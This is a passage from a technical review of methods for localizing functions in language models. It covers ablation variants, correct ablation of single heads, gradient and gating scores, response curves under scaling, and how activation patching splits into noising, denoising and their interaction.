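In many models, the choice between zeros and averages hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of problems. When *Through the Looking Glass* removed the components it had identified as necessary for a prediction, zero, mean and resample ablation gave results within seven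 percentage points of each other. The choice among the three methods mattered much more when it removed all the other components instead.

Zero and mean ablation probably agree because the average output in these models is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated small sets of units and compared the drops in grammatical accuracy. The drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations were tiny. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. The experiment ablated units rather than whole heads, but it suggests that GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on ablation, is unusually sensitive to the choice between zero and mean ablation.

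In one case, the choice between zero and mean ablation reversed the conclusion. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* studied a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's internal vectors into many features. Zeroing head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, and a draft write-up had named this head as the feature's source. Under mean ablation, removing the same head raised the activity by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%.

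The post concludes that no single head drives the feature, but mean ablation may have missed a contribution from head 3. The average, μ, was taken over the test prompts, all of which contained a repeated word. If head 3 signals "this word has occurred before" in much the same way on all of them, the signal is part of μ, and mean ablation leaves it in place. Replacing the head's output with an average over prompts without repeated words would test this. The result also comes from one layer of one model.

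Mean ablation can also be too mild to tell components apart. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* found that mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. The paper therefore replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, and it interprets a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads compared with removing them completely.

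### Removing one head and not a slice of all of them

Every version of ablation assumes that the researcher has replaced the output of one component and nothing else. For attention heads, a natural way to write the code breaks this assumption. In each layer of GPT-2 small, the following happens at every token position:

1. Each of the 12 heads computes 64 numbers.
2. The layer joins them into one list of 768 numbers, in which the first 64 belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on.
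3. The layer multiplies this list by a 768 × 768 matrix, the output projection, which yields 768 new numbers.
4. The layer adds the new numbers to the residual stream.

After step 2, each head has its own slice of the list. Step 3 then mixes the slices, because each new number is a weighted sum of all 768 old ones. To remove one head, the researcher therefore has to zero its slice before the projection in step 3. Zeroing the same slice afterwards deletes a twelfth of the layer's output coordinates, each of which contains contributions from all 12 heads.

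Removing a head is different from zeroing a coordinate of the layer's output. Suppose a layer has two heads that each compute a single number, 2 for the first and 3 for the second. The projection turns these into 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) and 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3), so the layer's output is their sum, (5, −1). Removing the first head leaves (3, −3). Zeroing the first coordinate of the output leaves (0, −1), which matches neither head's contribution.

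For the correct version, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a switch for each head to the head-by-head sum:

layer output = ξ₁z₁W₁ + ξ₂z₂W₂ + … + ξₙzₙWₙ

Here zᵢ is what head i computes, Wᵢ is its block of the projection matrix, and ξᵢ is 1 normally and 0 when the head is off. Li and Janson also replaced heads before the projection, which has the further advantage in optimal ablation of preventing the fitted constant from writing to directions the head cannot reach.

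Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the incorrect version in an existing piece of ablation code and measured how much it changes the results. In the test, a copying task, GPT-2 small sees four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads with the correct and the incorrect version and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the right word. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Two random lists of five would also have no overlap 84% of the time, so the incorrect scores are almost no help in identifying which heads matter. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again had no overlap.

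Huang does not estimate how many published results contain this mistake, but it is easy to test for. Huang's code checks on a small model that the intervention zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input, leaves the rest unchanged, and has no effect once switched off.

### Floors and ceilings

A correct ablation can still appear to have no effect if the metric is insensitive to the damage. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right and 0% of a set of simple additions. Ablation cannot lower its accuracy on the additions, and it lowers accuracy on the copying prompts only if the damage is large enough for another word to become more probable than the right one.

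Log-probability has neither problem. It averaged −0.83 nats on the copying task, which corresponds to a probability of about 44% for the right word, and −7.44 nats on the additions. An ablation that lowers log-probability by 0.4 nats reduces the right word's probability by about a third. If that probability started at 44%, it would drop to about 29%, and the right word could still be the model's first choice, so accuracy might not change. The logit difference also changes continuously, so it avoids the same problem.

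### Matched controls and held-out prompts

Ranking 144 heads by their effect always produces a top five, even if the differences are noise. The top scores are also likely to be too high, because selection favors heads that happened to score well on the chosen prompts. Huang therefore split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the five heads with the largest effects on one half, and measured their effects on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

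Removing almost any part of a network may do some damage, so Huang also compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 layer-matched sets, which had the same number of heads from each layer but excluded the chosen five. The layer-matched sets control for the possibility that removing any heads from those layers would do as much damage.

| Heads | Average cost of removing one head (nats, held-out prompts) | Range |
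|---|---|---|
| The chosen five | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of sets) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of sets) |

None of the 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest possible with 1,000 draws. The layer-matched comparison gave the same p-value. Both comparisons average the effects of removing one head at a time, and Huang did not remove the five heads together.

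The five heads clearly matter for the copying task, but this does not show that they specialize in copying. Huang found that removing one of them raised the loss by about 0.27 nats on the additions and by 0.139 nats more than that on the copying task. For random sets of heads, this difference between tasks averaged 0.011 nats, but about 8% of the sets had a difference at least as large as that of the chosen five (p = 0.078). In a single rerun that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). The evidence was much stronger in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

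The additions are a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small cannot do them, so a lower log-probability for the right sum may only reflect general disruption. The heads' positions also suggest that they do something general. Three of the five are in the first layer (0.0, 0.7 and 0.10), and the others are 1.3 and 11.0. Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, need the output of a head in an earlier layer, so the three in the first layer cannot be induction heads. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may come from removing the heads' average output.

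Larger models give mixed evidence on specificity. The five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal cut performance on GSM8K by 40.6% reduced performance on general tasks by only 1.0%, and removing five random heads cut GSM8K by about 6%. That is a fairly specific effect. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, reached the opposite conclusion for sets that also include MLPs. They studied five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, and chose for each task the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. They zeroed these sets and measured accuracy on 200 held-out prompts, with random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLPs as a control:

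necessity = (accuracy with the control removed − accuracy with the chosen set removed) / original accuracy

Necessity was clearly positive for five of the six tasks. But removing the set of components chosen for a task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets chosen for other tasks. With a different method of ranking components, the gap was 5.4 points. The sets overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation did not change the conclusions. A random control would not have revealed this lack of specificity, because removing a component that every task needs will reduce accuracy on each task more than removing random components.

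### What large and small effects support

A large ablation effect shows that the model's output on the tested prompts depends on having the component's usual output rather than the replacement. Huang lists five claims of increasing strength: correlation, decodability (the information can be read from the component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. The GPT-2 results support an intervention effect but nothing stronger. An experiment must also test other tasks the model can perform to show a specific causal contribution, and it needs evidence about what the component reads and writes to show a mechanistic role.

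The choice of replacement affects how strongly a large effect indicates that a component supplies information about the prompt. A large effect under zero ablation may only mean that the model relies on a constant part of the component's output. Optimal ablation replaces the output with the constant that minimizes the loss on a set of prompts. If the loss stays large and the fitting found the best constant, the model depends on something in the output that varies across those prompts.

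Small effects are harder to interpret. A small effect when a constant replaces a component's output shows that the model can nearly reproduce its predictions without the component's prompt-specific output, but the model may still have used that output in the normal run. Another component may carry the same information, or later components may compensate for the ablation, the problem that *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses. The metric may also be at its floor or ceiling, and under mean or optimal ablation the constant may perform part of the component's function.

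*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a small effect can be misleading in a related experiment. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from a layer's activations, then delete the direction the probe uses and check whether the model still performs its task. If performance hardly changes, they conclude that the model did not need the quantity. But when Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations, it was as accurate as the first in every case, so the deletion had not removed the information. When Jiang repeatedly trained a probe and deleted what it read, most of the task performance turned out to depend on representations that had looked irrelevant. Ablating a head deletes its whole output, not just one direction, but it also leaves any other copy of the information in the residual stream.

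## Scaling a component up or down

Scaling multiplies a component's output h by a number α, and zero ablation is the case α = 0. The component's response curve, f(α), is the value of the metric when the component outputs αh and everything downstream recomputes. The normal run gives f(1). Three common ways of scoring a component each measure a different property of this curve.

| Method | Reading |
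|---|---|
| Zero ablation | f(1) − f(0) |
| Gradient score | f′(1), the slope at α = 1 |
| Amplification (here, doubling) | f(2) − f(1) |

All three readings are equal if the curve is a straight line, but otherwise they can differ a lot and rank components differently.

### A worked example

LayerNorm is enough to bend the curve. Take the earlier two-coordinate example, where one component writes (3, 0), the rest of the model writes (0, 4) and the normalisation divides by the length of the sum. This time, let the readout be the first coordinate. Scaling the component gives the stream (3α, 4), so

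f(α) = 3α / √(9α² + 16)

f′(α) = 48 / (9α² + 16)^(3/2)

The three readings are

- zero ablation: f(1) − f(0) = 3/5 − 0 = 0.6
- gradient: f′(1) = 48/125 = 0.384
- doubling: f(2) − f(1) = 6/√52 − 3/5 ≈ 0.23

The curve starts steep and flattens as α grows, because the component makes up an increasing share of the length it is divided by. The output stays below 1 however large α gets. If the divisor were frozen at 5, the curve would be the line 0.6α and all three readings would be 0.6.

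Now suppose the component writes (12, 0) instead. Zero ablation gives 0.95, the gradient 0.09 and doubling 0.04. By ablation this component matters more than the one that writes (3, 0), but by the other two measures it matters much less. A small gradient can therefore mean that a component does little, or that it does so much that a bit more or less makes little difference.

Attention can also make the effect of scaling nonlinear. Amplifying an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit further reduces the name movers' attention to "John", but attention weights can't fall below zero. Once that attention is close to zero, more amplification can barely reduce it.

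Multiplying a component's output by α scales both its average μ and its prompt-specific part δ(x). To scale only δ(x), researchers can replace the output with μ + αδ(x), which gives mean ablation at α = 0.

A gradient score also needs a metric that can have a nonzero slope at the normal run (α = 1), such as the logit difference or the loss on the right answer. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions is unsuitable because it is zero at α = 1 and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero for every component. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) shows this in an experiment that partly replaced components' outputs with zeros or averages, under 2,304 conditions. For replacement strengths between 0.01 and 0.03, the effect grew with the square of the strength (median fitted power 2.000 to 2.001).

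### Gate-based head scores

The best-known gradient score for heads comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They multiplied each head's output by a gate ξ, normally 1, and scored the head by

importance = average over inputs of |∂loss/∂ξ| = average of |h · ∂loss/∂h|

This score is the steepness of the response curve at α = 1, with the loss as the metric. Computing it for all heads takes one forward and one backward pass per input, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each head. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied the same score to a language model with 66 billion parameters.

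Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial, because without it, inputs where a head helps cancel out inputs where it hurts. But the resulting score doesn't distinguish helping from hurting. In their English-to-French translation model, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention, and for 4 of those 8, the translations improved.

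They then removed heads in order of increasing score. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without a noticeable drop in performance, but performance fell sharply when more were removed. This order worked better than ordering heads by the effect of removing each one alone, which is surprising if the gradient is treated as a quick approximation to ablation. However, the two rankings also used different metrics (the loss in one case, translation quality or accuracy in the other), and only the gradient scores were absolute values normalised within each layer. The result supports using the score to choose which heads to prune, but it doesn't show that the slope at 1 predicts the effect of removing a head.

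*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) bounds the loss increase from switching heads off, using a first-order term from the gradient scores and a quadratic term that grows with the size of the output projection and the heads' activations. The gradient is therefore least reliable for heads that write large vectors, as with the component that wrote (12, 0).

### Causal Head Gating

All of these scores vary one head while the others stay at full strength. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fitted the gates of all heads jointly. Each head gets a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its result before the output projection. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the gates to minimise

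loss = −log P(correct text, given the gates) − λ × (sum over heads of s(gate))

Here s is a function that increases with the gate (a clipped inverse sigmoid). The second term is there because the first has no effect on the gate of a head that doesn't matter. Such a gate might stay near 1 simply because nothing moved it, and it would then look like the gate of an essential head. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates in three steps:

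1. Fit with λ = 0, to get a common starting point.
2. Continue from there with λ > 0, which nudges every gate towards 1. Call the result G⁺.
3. Go back to the starting point and continue with λ < 0, which nudges every gate towards 0. Call the result G⁻.

A head that matters resists one of the nudges, and a head that doesn't matter follows both.

| Class | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
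| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

Nam and colleagues tested this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of task, using ten random seeds each. On the syntax tasks, 63% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and 26% had a facilitation score that high. The figures for the commonsense tasks were similar, at 65% and 27%. The models used more of their heads for mathematics, where 53% were facilitating and 39% were irrelevant.

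To check the scores, they set the gates to G⁺ and switched heads on and off in order of score. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the correct text, switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it until none were left. This confirms that the fit worked, but it doesn't show that the scores are faithful to the unmodified model, because the test used the same gated model that the scores came from.

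The scores also agreed with activation patching. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads identified by patching on six word tasks and on abstract pattern tasks had significantly higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head could look irrelevant in one fit and facilitating in another.

That variation is large. The table shows the percentage of heads that score at least 0.5, as a range across the four models.

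| Task | Facilitating in every seed | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every seed | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 68–73 | 0–0.2 | 51–59 |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7 | 57–75 | 0–0.6 | 22–56 |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3 | 74–81 | 0.1–1.3 | 14–47 |

The overall distribution of scores barely differed between models, so the number of heads a task needs seems stable, although the heads themselves mostly vary from model to model, at least for syntax and commonsense. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

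Joint fitting helps when either head A or head B alone is enough, so that single ablations miss both. G⁺ keeps both heads, while G⁻ can drop either one but not both. If G⁻ drops B, the method classifies A as facilitating and B as irrelevant, and another seed may give the reverse. Running the method several times can therefore reveal the redundancy, if one compares the runs instead of averaging them.

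The fitted gates don't show which heads the model relied on before gating. On IOI, for example, a fit could in principle keep some backup name movers and drop the name movers they normally stand in for. "Facilitating" means that the model needs the head once the fit has turned down dispensable heads, and "irrelevant" means only that the fitted model can do without it. The objective also rewards correct text rather than resemblance to the original model, so a gate may be low because the model does better without the head. The method gates only heads, so it gives no scores for MLPs.

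A contrastive version of the method can at least separate parts of a task. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to preserve performance when the prompt showed ten examples of a task and destroy it when the prompt described the task in words, or the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singulars into plurals, gates fitted to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy with instructions from 98% to 0%. The opposite gates separated the two poorly, since they lowered accuracy with examples to 0% but also lowered accuracy with instructions from 98% to 21%.

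### Learned multipliers as an explanation

Gates between 0 and 1 can only weaken a head. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, allowed multipliers that strengthen, weaken or reverse an output. They learned one for each attention layer and MLP at each token position, mainly in GPT-2 models, on IOI and on prompts that contradict a known fact ("The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:"). Each output becomes

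h × (1 + βa)

where a is the learned number and β sets the strength and direction for the whole model. Training rewards three things. With β = 1 the model should prefer the right answer and with β = −1 the wrong one, the predictions should otherwise stay close to the original (which the paper calls faithfulness, a different sense from either one above), and most of the a's should be near zero. The surviving values form a map of where the answer can be changed.

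The method needs few parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one intervention per layer and position, it learns 912 parameters, whereas learning a vector to add at each place requires about 1.46 million. This restriction also limits how much the method can change the model's answers. In one comparison on the capital-city prompts in GPT-2 small, answers on test prompts still fell short of flipping by an average of 1.57 logits, compared with 0.12 for added vectors.

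Stoehr and colleagues also used the scores from other methods as the multipliers. Scores from activation patching and from its gradient approximation flipped GPT-2 small's answer on a capital-city prompt and on a second prompt. Scores from direct logit attribution did not, though they were much larger. All the methods highlighted some of the same places, such as the name of the wrong capital, but two prompts are very little evidence that the methods agree.

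Training penalises large multipliers, so it favours places where a small change moves the logits a lot. The multipliers are therefore closer to measuring the slope at 1 than the drop from 1 to 0 that ablation measures. A component whose curve has already flattened by 1 could be essential and still get a multiplier near zero.

### Measured response curves

Few researchers have published full response curves for the output of a whole head or MLP in a language model. The closest results scale part of a head's output. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked models questions such as whether a festival should pick a Chinese or a Caucasian American presenter for a talk on Feng Shui, with "either" as a third option. Their metric is how much more the model leans towards naming a person when one of the two belongs to the culture in question. They chose two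 or three heads per model and scaled only what those heads gain by attending from that person to the cultural item:

output = output without this attention + α × (normal output − output without this attention)

The table gives the change in the metric relative to the normal run, for the four chat-tuned models.

| α | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Nemo-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −23% | −13% | −12% | −16% |
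| 0.5 | −9% | −5% | −6% | −5% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +8% | +5% | +8% | +2% |
| 3 | +9% | +7% | +11% | −2% |

None of the curves is straight. In Mistral, raising α from 0 to 1 adds 23 points, from 1 to 2 adds 8, and from 2 to 3 adds 1, flattening as in the worked example. In Llama the curve turns down, so testing only α = 3 would suggest that the heads slightly weaken the behaviour, while removing the attention would suggest that they support it. In the base version of Mistral, before chat tuning, the curve steepens at first, with a 9% drop from removing the attention and a 13% gain from doubling it. One therefore can't assume that amplification understates the effect ablation would find.

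Outside language models, Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, found flat curves when they scaled the attention to a sink, a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. In Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer that turns text into images, they multiplied this attention by factors from 1 down to 0 and measured how well the images matched their prompts. On 32 prompts, the average score, normally about 0.329, never changed by more than 0.001, and every confidence interval for the change included zero.

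These curves may describe the first token in the sequence rather than the real attention sinks. Wu and Summa say the sweep reduced attention by a factor of more than 44,000. That figure matches their check on the first token, which was the real sink less than 0.2% of the time. In a larger test on 553 prompts, they removed the real sinks completely and the score changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to +0.0007), so the endpoint looks flat for real sinks too.

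Although this metric stayed flat, removing the sinks visibly changed the images. In a separate test, masking the sinks changed the images about six times as much as masking the same number of random tokens. The scaling experiment also scaled the attention to one token, not a head's output, so it can't show that any head is unimportant.

### Why successful amplification is weak evidence

Researchers often amplify a component to steer a model, which means changing its behaviour by intervening on its activations. If the behaviour gets stronger, that doesn't show that the component normally produces it. The component's contribution in the normal run depends on the curve at scaling factors below 1, which amplification doesn't measure.

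Even when the effect grows linearly with the multiplier, flipping an answer by scaling up a head doesn't show that the head has a large effect at its normal scale. Suppose a model prefers the wrong name by 1 logit, and a head adds 0.05 to the logit difference in favor of the correct name. Multiplying the head's output by 25 adds another 1.2 and flips the answer, although removing the head would lower the difference by only 0.05. Whether steering works therefore depends on the multiplier, and there is no standard way to choose it. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025), which replicates an experiment that strengthens selected attention weights, calls the original choice of heads and factor somewhat arbitrary. The replication used a factor of 5 in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and tried both 5 and 50 in Llama 3.1 8B. Multipliers that large may also put the model in states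 it never reaches by itself.

The strongest evidence against the inference comes from *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025). The paper starts from an existing method for making Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, picks the 16 whose outputs best distinguish true from false answers, and adds a fixed vector to each. Editing 16 random heads the same way worked much worse (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which by the usual standards is good evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

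Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimised for truthful answers, still restricted to 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as editing all the heads, but so did editing 16 random ones. The earlier gap arose because the fixed vectors suited the chosen heads better. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were each as effective as a set of 16, though none of the 5 had stood out in the probes. If several unrelated heads can each control a behaviour, controlling it doesn't show that the behaviour comes from a particular head.

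These edits can push a head's output in any direction the head can write, while a multiplier can only rescale what the head already writes. Success with a multiplier is therefore somewhat better evidence, because the head's output must at least affect the behaviour in some way. It still doesn't show how much the head contributes at its normal strength. Measuring that also requires scaling the head down, and finding out whether the head is special requires scaling other heads in the same way. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a similar criticism of research that edits a model at a suggested location and takes success as confirmation, since success doesn't show that editing there was necessary or that another location wouldn't have worked better.

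Failure to steer a model through a component is also weak evidence that the component is unimportant. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* traced where five models write a wrong plus or minus sign during a calculation, and found that all of them settle on the sign in their last layers. Subtracting a single direction from the residual stream there corrected 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs on calculus problems in Llama-3.3-70B. The same intervention corrected almost none in Phi-4, where about 15 layers write the sign redundantly and the wrong sign typically leads by 17.8 logits. Those layers do produce the error, but subtracting one direction is too small a change to reverse it.

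## Activation patching and the interaction it contains

Ablation and scaling test what happens when a component's output disappears or changes in strength. Activation patching tests what happens when the output carries different information. The researcher chooses a clean prompt that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, then copies a component's output from one run into the other. On the IOI task, the clean prompt could be the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The metric for both is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The experiment has three steps:

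1. Run the clean prompt and store the component's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the output there too.
3. Run one of the prompts again, replace the component's output with the one stored from the other prompt, and let everything later recompute.

Step 3 can be run in either direction. Noising puts the corrupted output into the clean run and measures how far the metric falls. Denoising puts the clean output into the corrupted run and measures how far the metric rises. These are the tests of necessity and sufficiency mentioned earlier. The gap between their results can be larger than either result.

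### Four runs

Write Y(s, t) for the metric when the component's output comes from prompt t and the rest of the model runs on prompt s. With c for clean and x for corrupted, there are four possible runs:

| Run | Rest of the model | Component's output |
|---|---|---|
| Y(c, c), the clean run | clean | clean |
| Y(c, x), the noised run | clean | corrupted |
| Y(x, c), the denoised run | corrupted | clean |
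| Y(x, x), the corrupted run | corrupted | corrupted |

The two effects are

noising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, x)

denoising effect = Y(x, c) − Y(x, x)

Both measure what the metric gains when the component's output switches from corrupted to clean. They differ only in what the rest of the model is doing at the time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the difference between them the interaction:

interaction = Y(c, c) − Y(c, x) − Y(x, c) + Y(x, x)

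Adding this to the denoising effect cancels Y(x, c) and Y(x, x), which leaves Y(c, c) − Y(c, x). Therefore

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any model and any component. A positive interaction means that the component's clean output adds more to the metric when the rest of the model also has clean information, and a negative interaction means that it adds less.

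The terms come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. Interactions are familiar in that field. In one study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori*, alcohol raised the risk of infection in younger people and lowered it in older ones, so no single number describes its effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a convention in which noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches the denoising effect, so "natural indirect effect" can refer to either quantity.

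The four runs also divide up the whole difference between the prompts:

Y(c, c) − Y(x, x) = denoising effect + [Y(c, x) − Y(x, x)] + interaction

The term in square brackets is the effect of giving the rest of the model the clean prompt while the component stays corrupted. The interaction appears only when the component and the rest of the model are both clean, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

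### Why something always bypasses the component

Every component in a transformer has an interaction term because of the residual stream. The stream carries earlier results past the component to later layers, and the other heads in the same layer add their outputs to the stream at the same point. These earlier results and outputs make up the component's bypass. In models such as Pythia, which run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, a head's bypass also includes the MLP in its own layer.

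Patching changes the component's output but leaves the bypass with its values from the original prompt. Later attention layers, MLPs and normalisation steps then process the sum of the two. If they respond non-linearly, the effect of the patch depends on the values in the bypass.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that denoising gives the effect that travels only through the component, with the bypass held at its corrupted values. The effect is "pure" in this sense. But the researcher chooses the corrupted prompt, and the model never has to answer it when performing the task, so the denoising effect is no more the component's real importance than the noising effect is.

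### Either-or and both-needed

Suppose two components, A and B, together determine a metric that is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. Heimersheim and Nanda use two such cases, which behave like OR and AND gates. The table adds a third, in which each component contributes half.

| Rule | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Neither clean | Noising A | Denoising A | Interaction |
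|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The first two rows give numerical examples of the earlier point that a component can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. A researcher who ran only noising experiments would miss both components in the first row, and would miss both in the second by running only denoising experiments.

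Components in sequence are also a both-needed case when the later one depends on the earlier one's output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already contains what the earlier parts supplied.

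Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this pattern to classify the connections between components. They build one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Connections that appear only in the noising circuit count as both-needed, those only in the denoising circuit as either-or, and those in both as additive. They found that either-or connections typically link backup routes for the same function, while both-needed connections join different functions that the task requires. The classification depends on the cut-off used for each circuit. If one cut-off is stricter than the other, additive connections drop out of one circuit and are misclassified as both-needed or either-or. Chen and colleagues propose a score to detect this mismatch.

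### How large the interaction can be

Real effects vary in degree, so we need to know what makes an interaction large or small. Let Ψ(z) be the metric as a function of the residual stream z that the component writes to. Changing the prompt from corrupted to clean changes the component's output by a vector δ_M and the bypass by δ_B. Across the four runs, z lies at the four corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B.

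Denoising moves along the side δ_M that starts at the corrupted corner, and noising measures the same move along the opposite side. If the slope of Ψ in the direction δ_M is the same on both sides, the two effects are equal. A difference requires the slope to change as the bypass changes, which means that Ψ must be curved. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

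|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

The either-or and both-needed cases reach this limit. Let a and b be 1 when A and B are clean and 0 when they are corrupted. The both-needed rule is Ψ = ab, which has a mixed second derivative of +1, and the either-or rule is Ψ = a + b − ab, which has one of −1. The two changes each have length 1, so the interactions are also +1 and −1, and the bound on their size is 1.

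The interaction is zero if either the component or its bypass has the same output on both prompts. It is also zero if Ψ is additively separable, which is the earlier condition that the effects of the component and its bypass add up, even if neither effect is linear. The simplest example is an affine Ψ, which is a constant plus a linear function.

To test the role of distance, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of each of six IOI heads in GPT-2 small from its clean value to its corrupted value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction was negative for the name mover head 9.9 and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6.

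Ψ includes the metric, so a poor choice of metric can create an interaction by itself. Suppose a model is choosing between two names, the logit difference is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and two components each add exactly 2 to it on the clean prompt. Noising or denoising either component then changes the logit difference by 2. But the probability of the right name is 50% with neither component clean, 88% with one and 98% with both. Denoising one component therefore raises the probability by 38 percentage points, while noising it lowers the probability by only 10. This looks like partial redundancy, even though the two contributions add in the logits.

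### How far the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both effects for every attention head on several tasks and compared the rankings. They ran every patch instead of estimating its effect from gradients.

| Model | Task and corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, the two names swapped | 0.919 |
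| GPT-2 small | Gender bias | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | IOI, three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Greater-than | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity between the clean and corrupted prompts, which keeps δ_M and δ_B small. They give the same explanation for a 2020 result from Vig and colleagues, who found that the two effects were about equal for attention heads on a gender-bias dataset and assumed there was no interaction. The prompts in each pair differed by one pronoun.

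Similarity of wording can't be the whole explanation, though. The greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of the first year, which become 01 in the corrupted version. The disagreement depends on how far this change moves the activations and how nonlinear the later computation is between the original and corrupted activations, neither of which can be judged from the wording. A correlation over all heads also gives full weight to heads with almost no effect, whose order is partly noise, but on IOI the disagreement extends to the heads with the largest effects.

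### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

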